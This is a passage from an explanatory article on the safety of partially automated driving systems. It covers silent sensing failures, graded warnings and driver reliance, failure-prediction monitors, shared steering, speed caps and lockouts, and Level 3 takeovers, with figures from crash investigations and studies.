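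She also did not know how often drivers had turned the systems on. In one data set she cites, General Motors' Super Cruise had never been used in 28 percent of the vehicles that had it. A benefit that exists only while the system is on would be hard to detect across a whole fleet.

Ford says that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and Tesla cites its crash statistics in support of Autopilot. According to Cicchino, Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of freeway driving and found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. She also cites a study in which Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions, but another study found no meaningful difference in crash risk between GM vehicles with and without Super Cruise. In a statement from IIHS (2024),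 Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

Even a very good system could prevent only a small share of all crashes. In 2021, rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on interstates made up 6 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate driving, it could prevent at most 3 percent of all police-reported crashes, including some that emergency braking would have prevented anyway.

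Newer systems may do better, but a large new dataset records how drivers take over rather than how often they crash. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, about two-thirds of them from factory-installed systems. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, and in 323 of these the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of the 323, that vehicle was visible on video but was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared in it late or did not match it. Some of these may have been silent failures that an attentive driver caught. The recordings don't show which component was at fault. They also can't show how often drivers miss such failures, because every case is a takeover.

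### Earlier warnings

A graded warning could give an inattentive driver more time with fewer loud false alarms. The car could start with a soft tone or vibration when the evidence is weak, and sound a loud alarm only when the evidence is strong or time is short.

The warning has to leave time for the driver to react and for braking to take effect. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of them, the time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Conflicts took a median of about 2.1 seconds to resolve after the driver took over.

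The 78.5 percent figure is less serious than it sounds. If a car is closing at speed c on a vehicle at distance s, the time to collision is s/c. Wang and Zhou show that this time rises only when the closing speed is falling at a rate of more than c²/s. But stopping just short of a stationary vehicle takes only half that deceleration, c²/(2s). The time to collision can therefore keep falling for a while even when the driver is braking hard enough to stop in time.

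A more serious objection is that drivers may come to depend on the warning. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguished two kinds of dependence in the early 2000s. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it doesn't. In 2006, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens applied this distinction to people operating simulated drones. Participants whose alarm missed events relied on it less and checked for themselves more often, while those who got false alarms complied less readily. Later, with Jason McCarley, they found that false alarms could also reduce reliance.

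For drivers, the danger is reliance. A car that warns of nearly every stopped vehicle gives its driver a good reason to stop looking for them. Suppose that a driver without warnings misses a share m of hazards. Warnings then cover a share w of hazards and always prevent a crash, but the driver relies on them and misses a larger share, n, of the rest. The warnings still reduce crashes as long as:

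n < m / (1 − w)

If the warnings cover 80 percent of hazards, the driver would have to become five times as likely to miss the others to cancel the benefit. If they cover only 20 percent, a 25 percent increase in that likelihood would be enough. A warning that works well by day and badly at night could therefore be harmful at night, if drivers have learned during the day to rely on it.

There is little evidence on how much reliance drivers develop in cars. In the simulator study by Lees and Lee, even unreliable warnings helped distracted drivers react sooner. But each person drove for only about 27 minutes, too short a time to develop the habits that form over months of ownership.

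### Systems that predict their own failures

A car might also warn that its own software is about to fail, even if it has not identified a particular hazard. *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance* (2025) applies this approach to lane keeping, using a vision-language model, which is software that interprets images and produces text. The model combines video of the road with lane geometry and the car's motion to predict when lane keeping will work poorly, and explains why in plain language. It needs no access to the carmaker's software. An explanation could help the driver realise that the car won't cope, but nobody can take in much of one in the last three seconds before a crash.

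False alarms are a major problem for such predictions. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests monitors that estimate whether a self-driving model is heading for a collision. The best monitor detected 34 to 54 percent of collision episodes with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71 to 84 percent with one every 30 seconds. An alarm counted as a detection if it came between three seconds before the episode and the episode's end, so some detections may have come too late to help. The test used only 50 minutes of recorded driving, which is far too little to measure a tolerable rate such as one false alarm an hour.

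Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, tested whether models could predict if a driver would take over within three seconds. They used 162 hours of driving by 150 people, which included 1,793 takeovers. With one false alarm an hour, the best model predicted 28 percent of takeovers. Its median lead time was three seconds, the longest the test allowed.

But that model's inputs included the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel. When the researchers removed this information and used only recordings that ended at least a second before the driver acted, the models predicted at most 2 percent of takeovers. Most of their apparent success had come from detecting that the driver was already taking over, when a warning would be no use.

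These results don't prove that failures are unpredictable, because drivers also take over to leave a highway or change lanes, and a model could predict those decisions badly but failures well. Still, the results show how accurate a useful predictor would have to be. If silent failures were 83 hours apart, as in the earlier example, a predictor that caught 28 percent of them with one false alarm an hour would give about 300 false alarms for each failure it caught.

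The car could instead display its uncertainty all the time and leave the driver to judge when to take over. Tove Helldin and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator in 2013. Drivers who saw the display took over faster when needed, but also spent more time looking away from the road. That trade is reasonable if the display is accurate, but looking away becomes dangerous when the display shows high confidence and the software is wrong. In Philadelphia, the Ford's camera never identified the stopped cars as a threat, so such a display might well have shown no problem.

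Showing the driver what the car is about to do avoids part of this difficulty. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) proposes remedying silent failures with interfaces that help drivers anticipate events. If the windshield showed the car's planned path running straight through a stopped vehicle, the driver would know the car was not going to brake, even though the software had detected nothing. This might have helped the Swedish test drivers who looked at the obstacle and waited for the car to act, but it would not help a driver looking at a phone.

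### Sharing the steering

In many partially automated cars, only the system or the driver can steer at a time. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) calls this traded control and compares it with haptic shared control, in which both apply torque to the wheel at the same time. Under shared control, a driver can move the car sideways within its lane without switching the system off, and can feel through the wheel where the system is steering.

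The usual way to share steering is to add the system's torque to the driver's. Stronger system torque keeps the car in its lane better but makes it harder for the driver to steer. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), in *The Rules of Engagement*, propose admittance control, which avoids this compromise. The software converts the driver's torque into a change in its target steering angle, so the car holds its lane firmly when the driver applies no torque and still follows the driver's input.

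Drivers are also tempted to let go of the wheel when a car holds its lane that well. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, in *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS*, therefore designed a version of lane centring that stops when the car is already well centred and the driver is applying no torque to the wheel. It helps again only when the driver steers, much as power steering does. If the driver lets go for long, the car drifts until ordinary lane-keeping assistance stops it from leaving the lane.

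Six drivers tested this design on a straight one-kilometre road at 50 km/h (31 mph). Engagement was measured as the torque each driver applied multiplied by the speed at which the wheel turned. Drivers did more work than with conventional lane centring and less than in manual driving. The test shows that the design makes people steer, but not that it makes them attentive, because the drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and met no hazards.

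Three engineers who worked for JTEKT, which makes steering systems, suggest that shared steering could make driver monitoring unnecessary. The Mountain View crash is a good reason to doubt this, because the Tesla had detected torque on the wheel for about two-thirds of the time Autopilot was on.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a larger survey of 1,260 owners. Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on when the driver steered within the lane, while Tesla's and General Motors' stopped centring the car. Owners watched a video of their car passing a trailer whose wheels touched the lane line. Those whose systems allowed shared steering were 40 percent less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48 percent less likely when the trailer was weaving.

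Most owners in both groups believed their system allowed shared steering, so the difference probably came from habit rather than knowledge of the design. Drivers who have to reactivate the system each time they steer may become reluctant to intervene. But the survey measured what people said they would do, and the four makes differ in other ways that could affect the answers.

The two fatal Ford crashes also show the limits of shared steering. BlueCruise allowed it, but the NTSB found that the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel and that the Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms on it. Shared steering can keep drivers active only if they have a reason to hold the wheel, so the NTSB considers its benefit limited to hands-on systems.

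Its main drawback is therefore the loss of hands-free driving, which many buyers want. Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council argues in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (2024) that regulators should prohibit both features at Level 2, because the driver remains responsible for manoeuvres that the car makes.

### Limits on use

Carmakers can also stop people from using partial automation where it works badly or after they have ignored its warnings. These limits don't rely on the driver's judgement, and most are cheap because they need only software. The two Ford crashes suggest what each kind of limit might achieve.

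| Limit | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-free driving only on mapped roads | No change; already in force | No change; already in force |
| Speed no higher than the posted limit | 70 mph instead of 75 | 45 mph instead of 72 |
| Emergency braking always on | No change; it was on | No change; it was on |
| Lockout or controlled stop after ignored warnings | Unlikely to apply; the driver had answered earlier notices within two seconds | Unlikely to apply; the car rated her gaze as on the road for the last five seconds |

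A speed cap would have made the biggest difference, at least in Philadelphia. The Ford was going 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Braking at 0.7 g, it would have needed about 250 feet to stop from 72 mph but less than 100 feet from 45. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. Ford's speed-limit feature would have helped less, because it could still have allowed 65 mph there.

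In San Antonio, a cap at the posted limit would have taken only 5 mph off the car's speed. A cap based on what the system can do might have helped more. A limit of 65 mph would at least have allowed Ford's adaptive cruise control to slow for the Honda, though the system might still have failed to recognise it in the dark. Drivers would also dislike driving at 65 mph in faster traffic, and many would switch the system off. They would then have to steer for themselves, which would not be bad for safety.

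Keeping emergency braking on costs little, since anyone who objects to phantom braking can still drive without the automation.

Lockouts deter drivers from ignoring warnings, but they don't necessarily make drivers watch the road. In the month-long Tesla study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers responded to warnings sooner but looked away from the road more, and repeated lockouts did little to change one driver's behavior.

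A controlled stop is meant for a driver who has fallen asleep or become ill, and it is clearly better for that driver than carrying on. But a car that stops in its lane on a highway becomes a stationary vehicle, the kind of hazard that other partially automated cars handle worst. Pulling onto the shoulder is safer, but the car then has to find a shoulder and change lanes without the driver's help.

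### Removing the duty to watch

At Level 3, drivers no longer have to watch the road, but they still have to take over when asked, perhaps after half an hour of watching a film. Wang and Zhou cite research by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, but the UN rules normally guarantee only ten seconds. At 81 mph, the highest speed the rules allow, a car travels about 1,200 feet in ten seconds and about 3,000 feet in 25.7 seconds.

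Some drivers will not be ready to take over in time, so the car must be able to stop safely without them. Those who do take over quickly may still not understand the traffic around them, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. Because a Level 3 driver does not have to watch for hazards the system misses, Level 3 is an improvement only if the system detects hazards much more reliably than a Level 2 system does.

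A carmaker can meet that standard more easily by restricting Level 3 to simple conditions, such as traffic jams. But then the driver has to supervise a Level 2 system or drive manually for the rest of the trip, including at 75 mph on a dark highway. In a car that offers both levels, the driver may also mistakenly look away after the car has dropped to Level 2.

Another option is to have the person drive and the computer take control only when a camera shows that the driver has looked away for too long. Drivers would keep their skills and stay aware of the traffic, but they would lose the convenience that leads people to buy partial automation. They might also start to rely on the computer as a backup.

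Driverless operation removes the need for a driver to take over. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported on 56.7 million driverless miles. They estimated that the taxis had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. Waymo was studying its own cars, which operated in areas of a few cities that it had mapped in detail. The result is encouraging for such taxis, but it doesn't show that a carmaker could sell a private car that drives itself safely on any highway.

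Before developers can run vehicles without a human driver, they have to test them with safety operators, who need the kind of safeguards that Uber added only after the Tempe crash.
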